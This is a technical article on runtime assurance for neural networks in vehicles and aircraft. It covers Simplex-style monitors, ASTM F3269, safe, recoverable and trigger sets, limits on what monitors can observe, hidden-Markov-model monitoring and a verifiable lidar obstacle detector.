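# Runtime assurance for neural networks: monitors that see the whole system

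## What runtime assurance is and why neural networks are put under it

Runtime assurance (RTA) is a way of keeping a system safe while it operates. A simple monitor that engineers can verify supervises a component that they cannot verify, called the primary component. When the system comes too close to harm, the monitor transfers control to a trusted fallback, called the recovery function. Engineers have applied RTA to aircraft, road vehicles, spacecraft and walking robots. Much of the current interest comes from neural networks, which are functions with thousands to billions of numerical weights that a training procedure sets from examples.

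*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue by such a system in which the primary component was a human pilot rather than a neural network. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system worked from the aircraft's motion and did not need information about what had gone wrong in the cockpit. This makes the approach attractive for a black box, a component that engineers can judge only by its inputs, outputs and effects because its internal workings give no usable evidence of correctness.

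Suppose a vehicle is driving towards a stationary obstacle in its lane. A neural network estimates the distance to the obstacle from the camera image, and an ordinary speed controller converts that distance into a throttle or brake command. The network is the primary component, and the recovery function is full braking. Because the command depends on the network's estimate, it deserves no more trust than the network does. If the network reports 80 metres when the obstacle is 40 metres away, the controller will choose a speed suited to 80 metres, and something else will have to apply the brakes.

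### The gap that testing and proof leave open

One alternative is to show, before the vehicle leaves the factory, that the network never makes such an error. For conventional aviation software, the guidance document DO-178C explains how to do this. The developer must show that the software implements its requirements and does nothing else. Engineers derive tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code those tests exercise. If no test exercises a piece of code, either a test is missing or the code does something the requirements don't call for.

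Both halves of this argument fail for a learned component. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, notes that nothing in a learned component's source code traces back to a requirement. No weight in the camera network corresponds to "report the distance correctly in rain". Measuring code coverage is also uninformative, because the code that runs a network consists largely of loops of multiplication and addition, and almost any image will run them from end to end. Researchers have tried counting activated neurons instead of lines of code, but Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point to earlier work in which higher neuron coverage did not necessarily find more faults. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, attribute these difficulties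 to the fact that data determine a learned component's behaviour, rather than instructions as in ordinary software.

The data are also only a sample. Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace built a taxiing demonstration around a network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway centreline from camera images. They deliberately trained one version only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and the monitor had to intervene to keep the aircraft safe. Because this failure was contrived, it doesn't show how often a carefully trained network would need intervention. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a less contrived case among its benchmarks, a traffic-sign classifier that was right on 96% of German test signs, 88% of Belgian ones and 82% of Chinese ones, even though its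 developers had removed Belgian and Chinese sign types that the German set lacked.

More testing helps with this, but each test covers a single input, while formal verification covers a whole region of inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) defines the verification task for a network f, a set X of admissible inputs and a property ψ of the output as proving that ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X, or finding an x in X for which it fails.

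Verification tools are now strong enough to handle more than toy networks. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the leading verifier settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The networks included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A team at Stony Brook University built the runner-up in two months with an AI coding agent.

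The kind of property the tools check has changed less. Most of the benchmarks test whether the output stays correct when the input shifts slightly from a given sample, and the shift can be very small. For one set of networks that recognise indoor objects, it is a camera movement on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. The object-detection benchmark uses images of 52 by 52 pixels and replaces the detector's main body with a much smaller one, and the vision transformers have two or three layers.

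One benchmark resembles the vehicle example. A generator network takes a distance and four numbers that represent the surroundings, and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier must show that the two distances agree over small ranges of the five inputs. This lets the verifier work with five numbers instead of thousands of pixels. However, a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and a camera on a real road in low sun may capture others.

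Faster verifiers also won't solve the problem of specifying what to prove. The property that matters for the vehicle is that the reported distance is close to the true one. Proving it would require a formula over pixels that picks out, for example, the images showing an obstacle at 40 metres, and nobody has one. Delseny and colleagues list this problem, which they call specifiability, among the main obstacles to certifying machine learning. Zheng and colleagues make the related point that existing results hold under specified input sets and model assumptions, which someone must still connect to the system on the road.

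Proof at design time is more practical for small controllers. Zheng and colleagues cite work that verified a learned controller for emergency braking together with a model of the vehicle's motion. The 2026 competition also required tools to check safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables over an entire bounded state space. When the network is that small and the model of the physics is good, proof at design time may well be a better choice than a monitor, or at least belongs alongside one. The camera network doesn't meet these conditions, and large general-purpose models are even further from meeting them.

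### The parts, and one control cycle

The aviation standard for the alternative is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the international standards organisation ASTM. ASTM wrote it with unmanned aircraft in mind and lists this edition as active in its catalogue. The practice divides the system as follows.

The **primary component**, which ASTM calls the complex function, is any hardware or software that has not gone through accepted aerospace assurance. It normally supplies the output that drives the rest of the system.

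**External data** are "assured" if sufficient evidence shows that their source meets an acceptable level of rigour. The trusted parts may not use unassured data directly, so an input manager first conditions the data by dropping or flagging values that are out of range or malformed. It then checks whether independently measured quantities are consistent with each other under a known model of behaviour.

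The **monitor** receives the checked data and evaluates the whole system's behaviour, the primary component's output, or both. At any moment it selects exactly one source of control.

The **switch** accepts that selection from the monitor and from nowhere else, and passes on the output of the selected source alone.

The **recovery function** takes only assured data, must have its output ready when it is selected, and must keep the system within its bounds. If there are several recovery functions, the monitor needs a rule for prioritizing them.

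In the vehicle, one cycle might run as follows. The camera delivers an image, and the wheel sensors deliver a speed of 20 metres per second. The network estimates a distance of 62 metres, and the speed controller commands light throttle. The input manager checks that the speed is plausible and compares the new distance with the last one. If a cycle lasts a tenth of a second, the distance should have shrunk by about two metres. The monitor uses the checked speed and distance to calculate whether full braking now would stop the vehicle in time. It selects the speed controller if there is room to spare, and otherwise selects full braking, a command already available at the switch. The switch sends the selected command to the throttle and brakes, and the next cycle begins. After switching to full braking, the monitor may return control to the primary component if the situation becomes acceptable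 again.

While the 2021 edition was in ballot, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues described in *ASTM F3269* a draft that sent the network's output straight to the monitor. They reported that the working group was considering sending it through the input manager first, and the published edition does so. This makes sense because a malformed number from an untrusted component should not be able to disrupt the monitor that supervises it.

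### What the arrangement buys

The idea predates both the standard and the current generation of neural networks. Nagarajan and colleagues trace it to Seto and colleagues, who proposed the Simplex architecture in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade control systems during operation, and to Sha, who used it in aerospace in 2001. Sha summarized it as "using simplicity to control complexity". An engineer upgrading a system wants to try a new controller that performs better but has no track record, so they keep the old, well-understood one ready in case the new one misbehaves. Later work has added many variants, which differ mostly in how and when they switch between controllers.

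Under runtime assurance, only the small trusted parts need strong evidence. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying safety therefore does not get harder as the primary component grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the work when that component changes. The second benefit probably matters more for a network whose developers retrain it every few weeks. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, similarly describe a safety case that depends on the gate and not on whatever proposes the actions, but they add that a widely used way of building the gate does not achieve this.

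Runtime assurance reduces the amount of software that needs evidence but doesn't lower the standard of evidence, so it is easy to overstate how much work it saves. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the trusted parts must meet the assurance level that the primary component's function would have required. If distance estimation is safety-critical at the highest level, the monitor, the switch and the brakes must meet that level too.

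The trusted parts may not be small, either. Cofer asks whether engineers can define a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. For the vehicle, full braking is surely easier to verify, but it is less clear that the monitor is. If the monitor needs its own estimate of the distance to the obstacle, someone has to build a second perception system, which could be as hard to verify as the first.

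A network with a monitor still needs to be well designed. A vehicle with a very poor network and a perfect monitor would be safe, but it would brake most of the time. ASTM warns designers against using runtime assurance to make up for poor design, and Hobbs and colleagues also want some confidence in the primary component independent of the monitor.

### Three sets of states

A monitor needs an exact definition of "too close to harm." A system's state consists of the quantities that, together with future inputs, determine how the system will evolve. For the vehicle on its straight lane, these are its speed and its distance to the obstacle. Three sets of states determine what the monitor does.

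The safe set S contains every state in which no harm has occurred. Hobbs and colleagues write it with constraint functions φᵢ, so that S = {x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i}. The vehicle needs one constraint, which requires its distance to the obstacle to be at least some small clearance.

Being in S says little about the next second. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has hit nothing yet, and no controller can stop it from doing so. Hence the recoverable set R, which contains the safe states from which the recovery function can keep the system safe from then on:

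R = {x in S : if the recovery function takes over at x, the system stays in S at all later times}.

For the vehicle, R contains the states in which full braking brings it to rest before it reaches the clearance. R lies inside S by definition. It also has the useful property that a system which starts in R under the recovery function remains in R, so protection does not run out after a few seconds. R belongs to a particular recovery function, however. A wet road makes it smaller, and a fallback that could steer as well as brake might make it larger. (Readers who go to Hobbs and colleagues should know that their "constraint set" is S and their "safe set" is R.)

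The trigger set T contains the states in which the monitor leaves the primary component in control. T must lie inside R, because otherwise the monitor would leave the network in control in some states where braking can no longer help. In practice, T must also stop short of the edge of R, because the monitor checks the state only once per cycle, its computation takes time, and brakes need a moment to build up force. Until they do, the primary component's last command is still in effect, and that command may be full throttle. So from any state in T, the system must still be in R when the recovery function takes hold, whatever the primary component does before then. At 20 metres per second, a vehicle travels ten metres during half a second of total delay, and more if it is accelerating.

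So T ⊆ R ⊆ S. The margin between T and R causes false alarms, because the monitor will sometimes brake when the network would have slowed the vehicle by itself.

ASTM describes switching with two boundaries. Its "predefined bounds" correspond roughly to the edge of S, its "trigger threshold" is the edge of T, and it calls the space between them the recovery region. The nearest counterpart to R is ASTM's "recovery function coverage", the points at which designers can assure in advance that a recovery function will keep the system safe or restore its functionality. In one of ASTM's four scenarios, the system crosses the threshold and the recovery function takes over as planned, but the system still crosses the bounds. This is the expected result when a designer sets the threshold outside R.

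### What the monitor has to go on

All three are sets of true states, but the monitor has only measurements. In the cycle above, it got the distance from the network it was supposed to check. Comparing that distance with the previous one would catch a sudden jump, but not a constant error. If the network reports 20 metres too many in every frame, the reported distance still shrinks by two metres per cycle, as it should. The monitor then places the vehicle well inside T when it may already have left R, and neither the switching logic nor the strength of the brakes corrects that error.

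Cofer's taxiing monitors avoided the problem by estimating the aircraft's position from GPS, conventional image processing and inertial measurements, none of which passed through the network. ASTM's practice does not require this, and allows a monitor that evaluates only the primary component's output. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues took a stronger position in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems* (2023). They argued that meaningful safety properties often compare a component's output with other assured sensors or components, so monitoring a black box "requires a holistic system perspective". If they are right, a monitor that checks only the network's inputs and outputs will miss errors that matter, however well it is built. Whether they are right depends on which errors can be detected from which signals.

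## What the monitor must be able to observe

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second. Its brakes take a quarter of a second to act and then slow it by 8 metres per second every second. It travels 5 metres before the brakes act and 25 metres while braking, so it needs 30 metres to stop. The obstacle is exactly 30 metres away, but the network reports 80 and makes the same error in every frame. Comparing successive readings doesn't reveal a constant error, so a monitor that reads only the network's output leaves the speed controller in charge, and one cycle later full braking can no longer prevent the collision.

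The monitor would have received the same numbers if the obstacle had been 80 metres away and the network had been working perfectly. Leaving the controller in charge would then have been correct. Even a more sophisticated check of these numbers could not distinguish the two cases, because its inputs would be the same in both.

### A limit on every monitor

Wan and colleagues proved an inequality that extends this argument to observations that differ only partly, and it holds for every monitor. The inequality concerns two states, x and x′, and an action a that is viable in x but not in x′. A viable action keeps the system safe and leaves the recovery function able to take over afterwards. In the example, x is "obstacle at 80 metres, network accurate", x′ is "obstacle at 30 metres, network reading 50 metres too long", and a is light throttle. The state includes the network's error because that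 error affects what the controller will do next.

The monitor collects observations and then certifies a set of actions that the primary component may take. The inequality relates three quantities.

- The setwise risk α is an upper limit on the probability, in x′, that the certified set contains any action that is not viable. It covers the whole set because a primary component may submit several proposals until one passes, which matters for the same authors' theorem on replacing that component.
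- The lost usefulness β is an upper limit on the probability, in x, that the monitor withholds a although a is viable. This is a false alarm.
- The total-variation distance δ compares the probabilities of what the monitor may observe in x with those in x′. It is the largest difference between the two probabilities of any single event. It is 0 when the observations have the same distribution in both states, and 1 when the two states never produce the same observations.

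The theorem states that

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The action a is not viable in x′, so certifying it there is a failure, which has probability at most α. The monitor's decision depends only on its observations and perhaps on its own random choices, so the probability of certifying a is at most δ higher in x than in x′, and therefore at most α + δ in x. Usefulness requires the probability in x to be at least 1 − β, so 1 − β ≤ α + δ.

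For the monitor that reads only the network's output, δ is 0 and therefore α + β ≥ 1. If it lets the vehicle proceed in 95% of the harmless cases, it also does so in 95% of the dangerous ones. Watching for longer doesn't help if both states keep producing the same observations. Wan and colleagues credit this special case to 1988 work on supervisory control, which established that a supervisor cannot enforce a specification if two histories it can't tell apart require conflicting decisions. Their own contribution is to quantify the effect of partial ambiguity, where δ lies between 0 and 1.

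Giving the monitor the camera image as well would raise δ, since an obstacle at 30 metres usually looks different from one at 80. But the theorem only establishes what is impossible, so it doesn't show how to get a distance from an image. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) addresses the case where the safety conditions concern distances and speeds but the monitor receives only pixels. Such a monitor has to infer these quantities and allow for the uncertainty of its own predictions, so it contains a second perception system.

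### How far apart two states must be

Suppose the designer accepts a risk of 1% and a lost usefulness of 5%. The inequality then requires δ ≥ 0.94. Suppose also that the monitor has a radar whose distance reading has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2 metres. For two Gaussian distributions with the same spread and means d standard deviations apart, δ = 2Φ(d/2) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Setting δ to 0.94 gives Φ(d/2) = 0.97 and d ≈ 3.76, which is about 7.5 metres. A monitor with a single reading therefore can't meet both targets unless the two states are at least that far apart.

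Even a separation of 7.5 metres is slightly too small. The best cut-off then gives an error of 3% in each direction, which adds up to the permitted 6% but exceeds the 1% limit on one of the two errors. *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (Wan, Du and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact requirement for a Gaussian measurement and a single safety limit. The separation must be at least the sum of the normal quantiles for the two error levels, here 2.33 + 1.64 = 3.97 standard deviations, or 7.9 metres.

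In the vehicle, the monitor would let the speed controller continue only when the radar reads more than about 34.7 metres. With the obstacle at 30 metres, the radar reads that high 1% of the time. The monitor reaches the required 95% usefulness only when the obstacle is about 38 metres away. Between 30 and about 38 metres, it will often brake before it has to.

A risk of 1% per decision is far too high for a monitor that decides ten times a second. Lowering it to one in a million adds only five metres to the separation, bringing it to 6.4 standard deviations, or 12.8 metres. But the calculation assumes that the Gaussian distribution is accurate far out in its tails, and a real radar may well produce more large errors than the Gaussian predicts.

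Averaging n independent readings divides the required separation by √n, so four readings would reduce it from 7.9 metres to about 4. But if the obstacle has only just come into view, collecting three more readings takes 0.3 seconds, during which the vehicle travels 6 metres, more than the roughly 4 metres that averaging saves. Averaging also doesn't reduce a constant error. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls for state estimates that are fresh and have justified uncertainty bounds. At this speed, a reading two cycles old is wrong by 4 metres unless the monitor corrects for the motion.

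### The part of the state that decides safety

A monitor that knew the full state could tell which actions are viable, but it rarely needs that much information. Al-Eryani (2026) points out in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* that it needs to know only which side of the safety boundary the system is on. The vehicle's monitor does not need to know the obstacle's colour or the vehicle's position on the map.

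Control theory has a name for being able to recover the quantities that matter without necessarily recovering the rest: functional observability. Take a linear system

dx/dt = Ax + Bu,  y = Cx,  z = Fx,

where x is the state, u the known inputs, y the measurements and z the quantities of interest. Montanari, Duan and Motter (2024), in *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability*, call the system functionally observable if, for any unknown initial state, the inputs and measurements over some finite time determine the initial value of z uniquely. Ordinary observability is the special case in which z is the whole state.

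The test for functional observability uses a matrix O, formed by stacking the rows of C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of state variables. The system is functionally observable exactly when adding the rows of F to O does not raise its rank. After the effect of the known inputs is subtracted, the measurements and their rates of change determine only the product of O and the initial state, so a quantity of interest can be calculated from them only if its row in F is a linear combination of the rows of O.

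Let the vehicle's state be (d, v, b), where d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed and b is a constant error in the network's output. The distance falls at rate v, and the known throttle or brake command changes v. The monitor needs d and v.

In the first case, the monitor receives the network's output and the wheel speed. The output is d + b, so the rows of C are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The rates of change add only (0, −1, 0), a multiple of the speed row, so O has rank 2. Adding the row for distance, (1, 0, 0), would raise the rank to 3, so the monitor can't recover the distance however long it runs. This is why comparing successive outputs with the wheel speed doesn't reveal a constant error.

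If the monitor instead has only a radar that measures d, the row of C is (1, 0, 0), and its rate of change contributes (0, −1, 0). The rank is again 2, so neither arrangement makes all three variables observable, but these two rows cover distance and speed. The radar leaves out b, the network's error, which the monitor does not need in order to decide when to brake. Likewise, the F-16's ground-collision system did not need to detect that the pilot had passed out.

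Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so the safety margin is a nonlinear function of the state. The monitor can still calculate it here from d and v. For cases where a monitor can't recover such variables separately, *On Functional Observability of Nonlinear Systems and the Design of Functional Observers* (2025) gives a definition that applies directly: two different values of the quantity of interest must never produce the same measurements. The example also assumes that the obstacle is stationary. If it were a car that might brake, its acceleration would be an input unknown to the monitor, and the designer would need the extended conditions that *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (2026) develops for such inputs.

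Designers should choose their test carefully. A popular alternative checks one eigenvalue of A at a time, but Montanari and colleagues give a three-variable system that passes this test even though the quantity of interest can't be recovered. They prove that the test is reliable for some classes of system, including all those with a diagonalizable A. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (2022) adds that rank tests are numerically unstable for large systems.

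### Telling two states apart is not enough

A test programme could easily miss the problem with b. Suppose engineers place an obstacle at 30 metres and then at 80 metres, with a well-calibrated network both times. The outputs differ by 50 metres, so the monitor distinguishes the two situations and passes the test. But b was zero in both cases. In operation, the monitor must rule out all of the infinitely many dangerous combinations of d and b that fit the output.

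The observation-design paper by Wan and colleagues proves a general version of this for linear measurements with Gaussian noise. A safety limit constrains the state in a certain direction, here the distance d. The measurements need to capture only part of that direction to distinguish two given states that differ along it, but they must capture all of it to certify an action against the limit, unless a design-time argument bounds the missing part. When the measurements leave anything in the state unobserved, for almost every direction engineers can distinguish the two states perfectly but cannot certify an action without such a bound.

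The paper illustrates the problem with a constructed thirteen-variable model of a machine's internal clearances. A sensing plan optimized to distinguish safe from unsafe conditions needed about 8 measurements to test the clearance limit for a hot restart. But no number of measurements under that plan could certify the restart, because it left the average gap unmeasured. Moving 0.23% of the sensing effort to a full scan fixed this, although certification then took 127 measurements. The machine is invented, so the figures only show that the effect can be large.

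The number of falsified measurements a monitor can tolerate depends on the safety condition as well as the sensors. Al-Eryani modelled six mobile-network cells and calculated that a monitor could tolerate one falsified measurement channel when it had to keep every cell within its load limit, and three when only the total load mattered. A condition on three alternating cells allowed no more falsified channels than the condition on all six. A monitor that protects less may therefore need fewer trustworthy measurements, but the designer has to check this for each condition.

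### When the states stay ambiguous

Sometimes no affordable sensor can distinguish the two states. The inequality then rules out determining during operation which state holds, but Wan and colleagues describe three ways to keep the system safe without knowing.

The designer can exclude the dangerous state in advance. If a shuttle drives towards a fixed barrier in a fenced lane that nothing else can enter, there can't be an obstacle at 30 metres when the barrier is 80 metres away, so the monitor doesn't have to detect one. The safety case then depends on the fence, which someone has to inspect.

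Alternatively, the monitor can allow only actions that are viable in both states. At 10 metres per second the vehicle needs less than 9 metres to stop, so another tenth of a second of light throttle is viable whether the obstacle is at 30 metres or 80. A slow vehicle can therefore continue for a while even if the monitor cannot distinguish the two states.

If no such action exists, the monitor must switch to the recovery function. At 20 metres per second this means full braking, even when the road is clear for 80 metres. This keeps the vehicle safe, but if the ambiguity is always present, the vehicle will never travel far at that speed.

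When there are more than two candidate states, the monitor must track all of them. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) describes a method for this. After each action and observation, the method keeps only the safe states that the system could have reached from the previous candidates and that fit the new observation. It then looks for an action that is safe for every remaining candidate and leaves a safe choice at each later step, up to a fixed horizon. One of the paper's examples has a hidden bias with two possible values, much like the error b.

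Better observations shrink the set of candidate states, which can only increase the number of actions that are viable for all of them. Wan and colleagues conclude that under this scheme poor sensing makes the system more cautious but not less safe. This holds only if the true state is among the candidates. They also note that a designer who accepts a limited probability of harm has further options, and most probabilistic monitors are among them.

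### Inferring hidden states from a history

A sequence of observations can resolve an ambiguity in a single one. An object 0.6 metres wide at 30 metres appears as wide in a camera image as one 1.6 metres wide at 80 metres. After the vehicle has moved 2 metres closer, the image of the nearer object has grown by about 7% and that of the farther one by less than 3%. A monitor can combine this growth with the wheel speed to estimate the distance, if its camera resolves such small changes.

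The usual tool for such inferences is the hidden Markov model. In this model, the system moves between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities, and each state produces observations with fixed probabilities. The monitor never observes the state, so it keeps a probability for each possible state. At each new observation, it updates these using the transition probabilities, multiplies each by the probability of the observation in that state, and rescales them to add up to 1. It raises an alarm when the total probability of the dangerous states exceeds a threshold.

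van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, give a small example. A car is on a dry road, on ice or off the road, and its sensor gives the same reading, "icy", for the last two. After the readings dry and icy, the probability that the car has left the road is 1/10. After a second icy reading there are three possible histories. The one that ends on ice has probability 9/40, and the two that end off the road have probability 13/40 between them, so the risk is 13/22, or 59%. With an alarm threshold of 25%, a monitor that raises the alarm after two icy readings in a row is correct for sequences of up to three readings. It does not have to calculate any probabilities while the car is driving.

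Replacing the calculation with such a simple rule makes the monitor fast and easy to inspect, but someone must check that the rule never misses an alarm. Van der Maas and Junges prove that this check is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. Their tool nevertheless verified monitors covering up to 10²² observation sequences, in anywhere from seconds to more than an hour. They also built monitors with a conventional method that tests each candidate on up to 100,000 random sequences instead of verifying it. The resulting monitor missed alarms in 6 of 38 benchmarks. The verified guarantee assumes that the model is correct and covers short sequences, mostly of 9 to 25 observations in the reported results.

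That assumption is probably the weak point of the approach, because engineers usually have to estimate the probabilities from data. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of this estimation in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*. Their benchmarks included an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway, and two robots that must avoid each other. In one version of the robot benchmark, a monitor with an ordinary learned model underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, usually by a small amount. The team then replaced each learned transition probability with an interval and had the monitor report the highest risk that any model within the intervals allowed. This monitor almost never underestimated the risk, and its false alarms remained modest.

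The interval method took 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary model, but this would still fit into the vehicle's cycle of a tenth of a second. It did less well when the researchers withheld some of the state variables from the learner, and in one such benchmark it too underestimated the risk for some sequences. It also performed poorly on large models. On an airport model with 10,760 states, every learned monitor was far from the ideal one, and the experiment with 21,520 states did not finish within twelve hours. Older methods may be even less cautious. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) criticizes one approach for tracking only the most likely history, which gives no conservative estimate of the risk.

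It also helps to know whether a monitor that observes for long enough can tell which of two known models is producing its observations, for example a healthy system or a faulty one. *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (Kiefer and Sistla, 2015) proves that the monitor can do this with arbitrarily small error exactly when the total-variation distance between the two models' distributions over infinite observation sequences is 1, and that a computer can check this condition in polynomial time. When the condition holds, the probability of error falls exponentially with the number of observations.

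Two models can differ and still fail the condition, because the difference may appear only in frequencies measured over many restarts, and a monitor gets only one run. Even when the condition is met, the monitor is guaranteed only to tell the models apart eventually, and the vehicle at 30 metres had one cycle left.

### Choosing what to measure next

So far we have assumed that the monitor takes whatever its sensors deliver. It may also be able to choose what to observe, which can save energy, bandwidth and computing time. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013), an early paper on software monitoring, describes a system that switches monitoring off at times to reduce overhead and uses a hidden Markov model to estimate what happened in the gaps.

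Gaps in observation need not reduce accuracy. Grigore and Kiefer (2018), in *Selective Monitoring*, looked for monitors that skip as many observations as possible while still reaching a verdict as often as a monitor that reads everything. If each observation identifies the state, the best policy is essentially to keep skipping until one more skip could put the verdict in doubt. On 11 widely copied Java projects, this roughly halved the number of observations. But if the state is hidden, no algorithm can decide in general whether a policy with a given average number of observations exists. The state is hidden from the vehicle's monitor, so its designers have to use approximate methods.

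*Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring* (Udupa and Fu, 2026) tests one such method in simulation. A robot carries a sensitive chemical through a building, modeled as 45 connected locations, while other traffic moves at random. The monitor must predict whether the robot will fail within the next k steps, either by colliding or by visiting its destinations in the wrong order. It has ten proximity sensors but can query only one at a time, and each query misses what is there 15% of the time. A small neural network chooses the next query. Udupa and Fu trained it to reduce uncertainty about whether a failure is coming, with a penalty for using and switching sensors.

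The predictions were evaluated with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (lower is better). The trained policy was compared with random queries and with an ideal monitor that always knows the true state.

| Steps ahead | Random queries | Trained policy | True state known | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.056 | 0.015 | 75% |
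| 5 | 0.193 | 0.094 | 0.058 | 73% |
| 15 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.112 | 69% |

The trained policy also used about 12 to 15% less sensing in these three cases. Even the ideal monitor gets worse at longer range, because the traffic's future movements are random. Random querying is a weak baseline, though, and a sensible fixed schedule would have been more informative.

The monitor itself contains a neural network, the kind of component it is meant to check, but that network only chooses the queries. The monitor calculates the probability of failure from the answers and the hidden Markov model. Udupa and Fu prove that, for a given history of queries and answers, this probability does not depend on the policy that chose the queries. A badly trained network would therefore give the monitor less useful information, but would not affect how it calculates the probability from that information.

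Reducing average uncertainty is still a different aim from certifying actions. In their observation-design paper, Wan and colleagues show that the sensing plan that permits the most actions concentrates on the safety limits with the smallest margins. For the vehicle, this would mean measuring the distance most carefully when it is close to the stopping distance, even if something else in the scene is more uncertain. Their result applies to plans made before operation, and they caution that it does not directly apply to a monitor that revises its plan as measurements arrive.

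## Which signals the monitor may trust

The vehicle's designer now has good reason to connect every available signal to the monitor, including the radar, a lidar, the wheel sensors, and perhaps the lane lines and confidence score that the camera network produces alongside its distance estimate. Each signal can resolve an ambiguity that the others leave open, but any of them can be wrong, and a monitor that relies on a wrong signal may do worse than one that never received it.

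A signal that can only add reasons to brake needs much less evidence that it is reliable than one that can cancel braking. Suppose the radar detects an obstacle at 30 metres. If the monitor also brakes whenever the network's confidence is low, an error in the confidence score can at worst cause unnecessary braking. But if the monitor uses the lane lines to determine that the obstacle is in the next lane, an error in the lane lines can prevent braking and cause a collision.

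### Processing that the network and the monitor share

Faults can reach the monitor even if it reads nothing that the network produces. Before sensor data reach a network, ordinary software usually handles missing values, checks ranges and rescales numbers. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, note that it is tempting to connect the monitor after this software, because the monitor needs many of the same operations. If a filter meant to delete lidar points caused by raindrops also deletes the points from a low, dark obstacle, a monitor connected after the filter will miss that obstacle at the same time as the network.

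Civil aviation grades the rigour of software development from level A, the strictest, to level E. In the arrangement that Fenn and colleagues discuss, the monitor needs level A, while level C may be enough for the network. A filter that serves both must meet level A, because otherwise the monitor would depend on software with weaker evidence than its own. If the designer puts the monitor, the network and all the processing in one unit, the whole unit needs level A, and most of the saving from runtime assurance disappears.

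Fenn and colleagues suggest splitting the processing instead. A separate input-assurance function, much like ASTM's input manager, performs the operations that need high assurance. Routine steps that only the network needs, such as normalising the data, stay with the network at the lower assurance level. In the example, either the monitor would receive the lidar points before they reach the rain filter, or the filter would need level A.

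A further step is to give the monitor its own sensors. Fenn and colleagues report an objection from Jha and colleagues, who proposed a rival architecture in 2020. Jha and colleagues argue that the primary system's perception will surely have more resources than the monitor's, so the monitor should build its model of the surroundings from the primary system's inputs. This objection is serious if the monitor has to do the network's whole job, but much weaker if a far smaller job is enough.

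### A detector simple enough to analyse

In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) worked out how little a system needs to perceive to avoid a collision. They reviewed four fatal crashes involving automated control that had public investigation reports. In each one, the system had failed to detect, or had disregarded, something in its path: a truck, a pedestrian, a crash barrier or a trailer. To avoid such a collision, the system needs a line on the road that the vehicle must not cross and the distance to that line, but it does not need to know what the obstacle is. Underestimating the distance only reduces performance, but overestimating it is dangerous, so the overestimate needs a firm upper limit, which a safety calculation can then subtract from the estimated distance.

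For this job the team chose Depth Clustering, an existing lidar algorithm that contains no neural network. A lidar sends out a vertical fan of laser beams and measures the distance to whatever each beam hits. The algorithm moves up each column of points and calculates the slope between consecutive points. The slope is close to 0° on a flat road and close to 90° on the back of a truck. A change in slope above a set threshold, 10° in the team's tests, marks the start of an obstacle.

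Geometry also determines when the algorithm fails. A low obstacle far away can lie entirely below the first beam that clears the road, or catch a single beam so close to the ground that the slope stays under the threshold. Bansal and colleagues calculated the smallest detectable height at each distance. It goes up and down in jumps, because there are only so many beams, so they drew a straight line above all the jumps. The algorithm is then guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

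y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the lidar, its mounting and the threshold.

The guarantee holds under three conditions. At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle. The obstacle must be wide enough to catch a beam, which for one 64-beam lidar means 17 centimetres at 75 metres. Every beam must also return from the first solid thing it hits. Fog, dust and rain can break this last condition, as can very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule of thumb that haze cuts a lidar's range by a factor of 10 and dense fog by a factor of 100. A 75-metre range would shrink to 7.5 metres in haze and 75 centimetres in dense fog. That lidar's lowest beam first reaches the road 6.7 metres away, so in dense fog the guarantee covers nothing. The monitor therefore also needs a trustworthy measure of visibility, which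 the paper leaves to other work.

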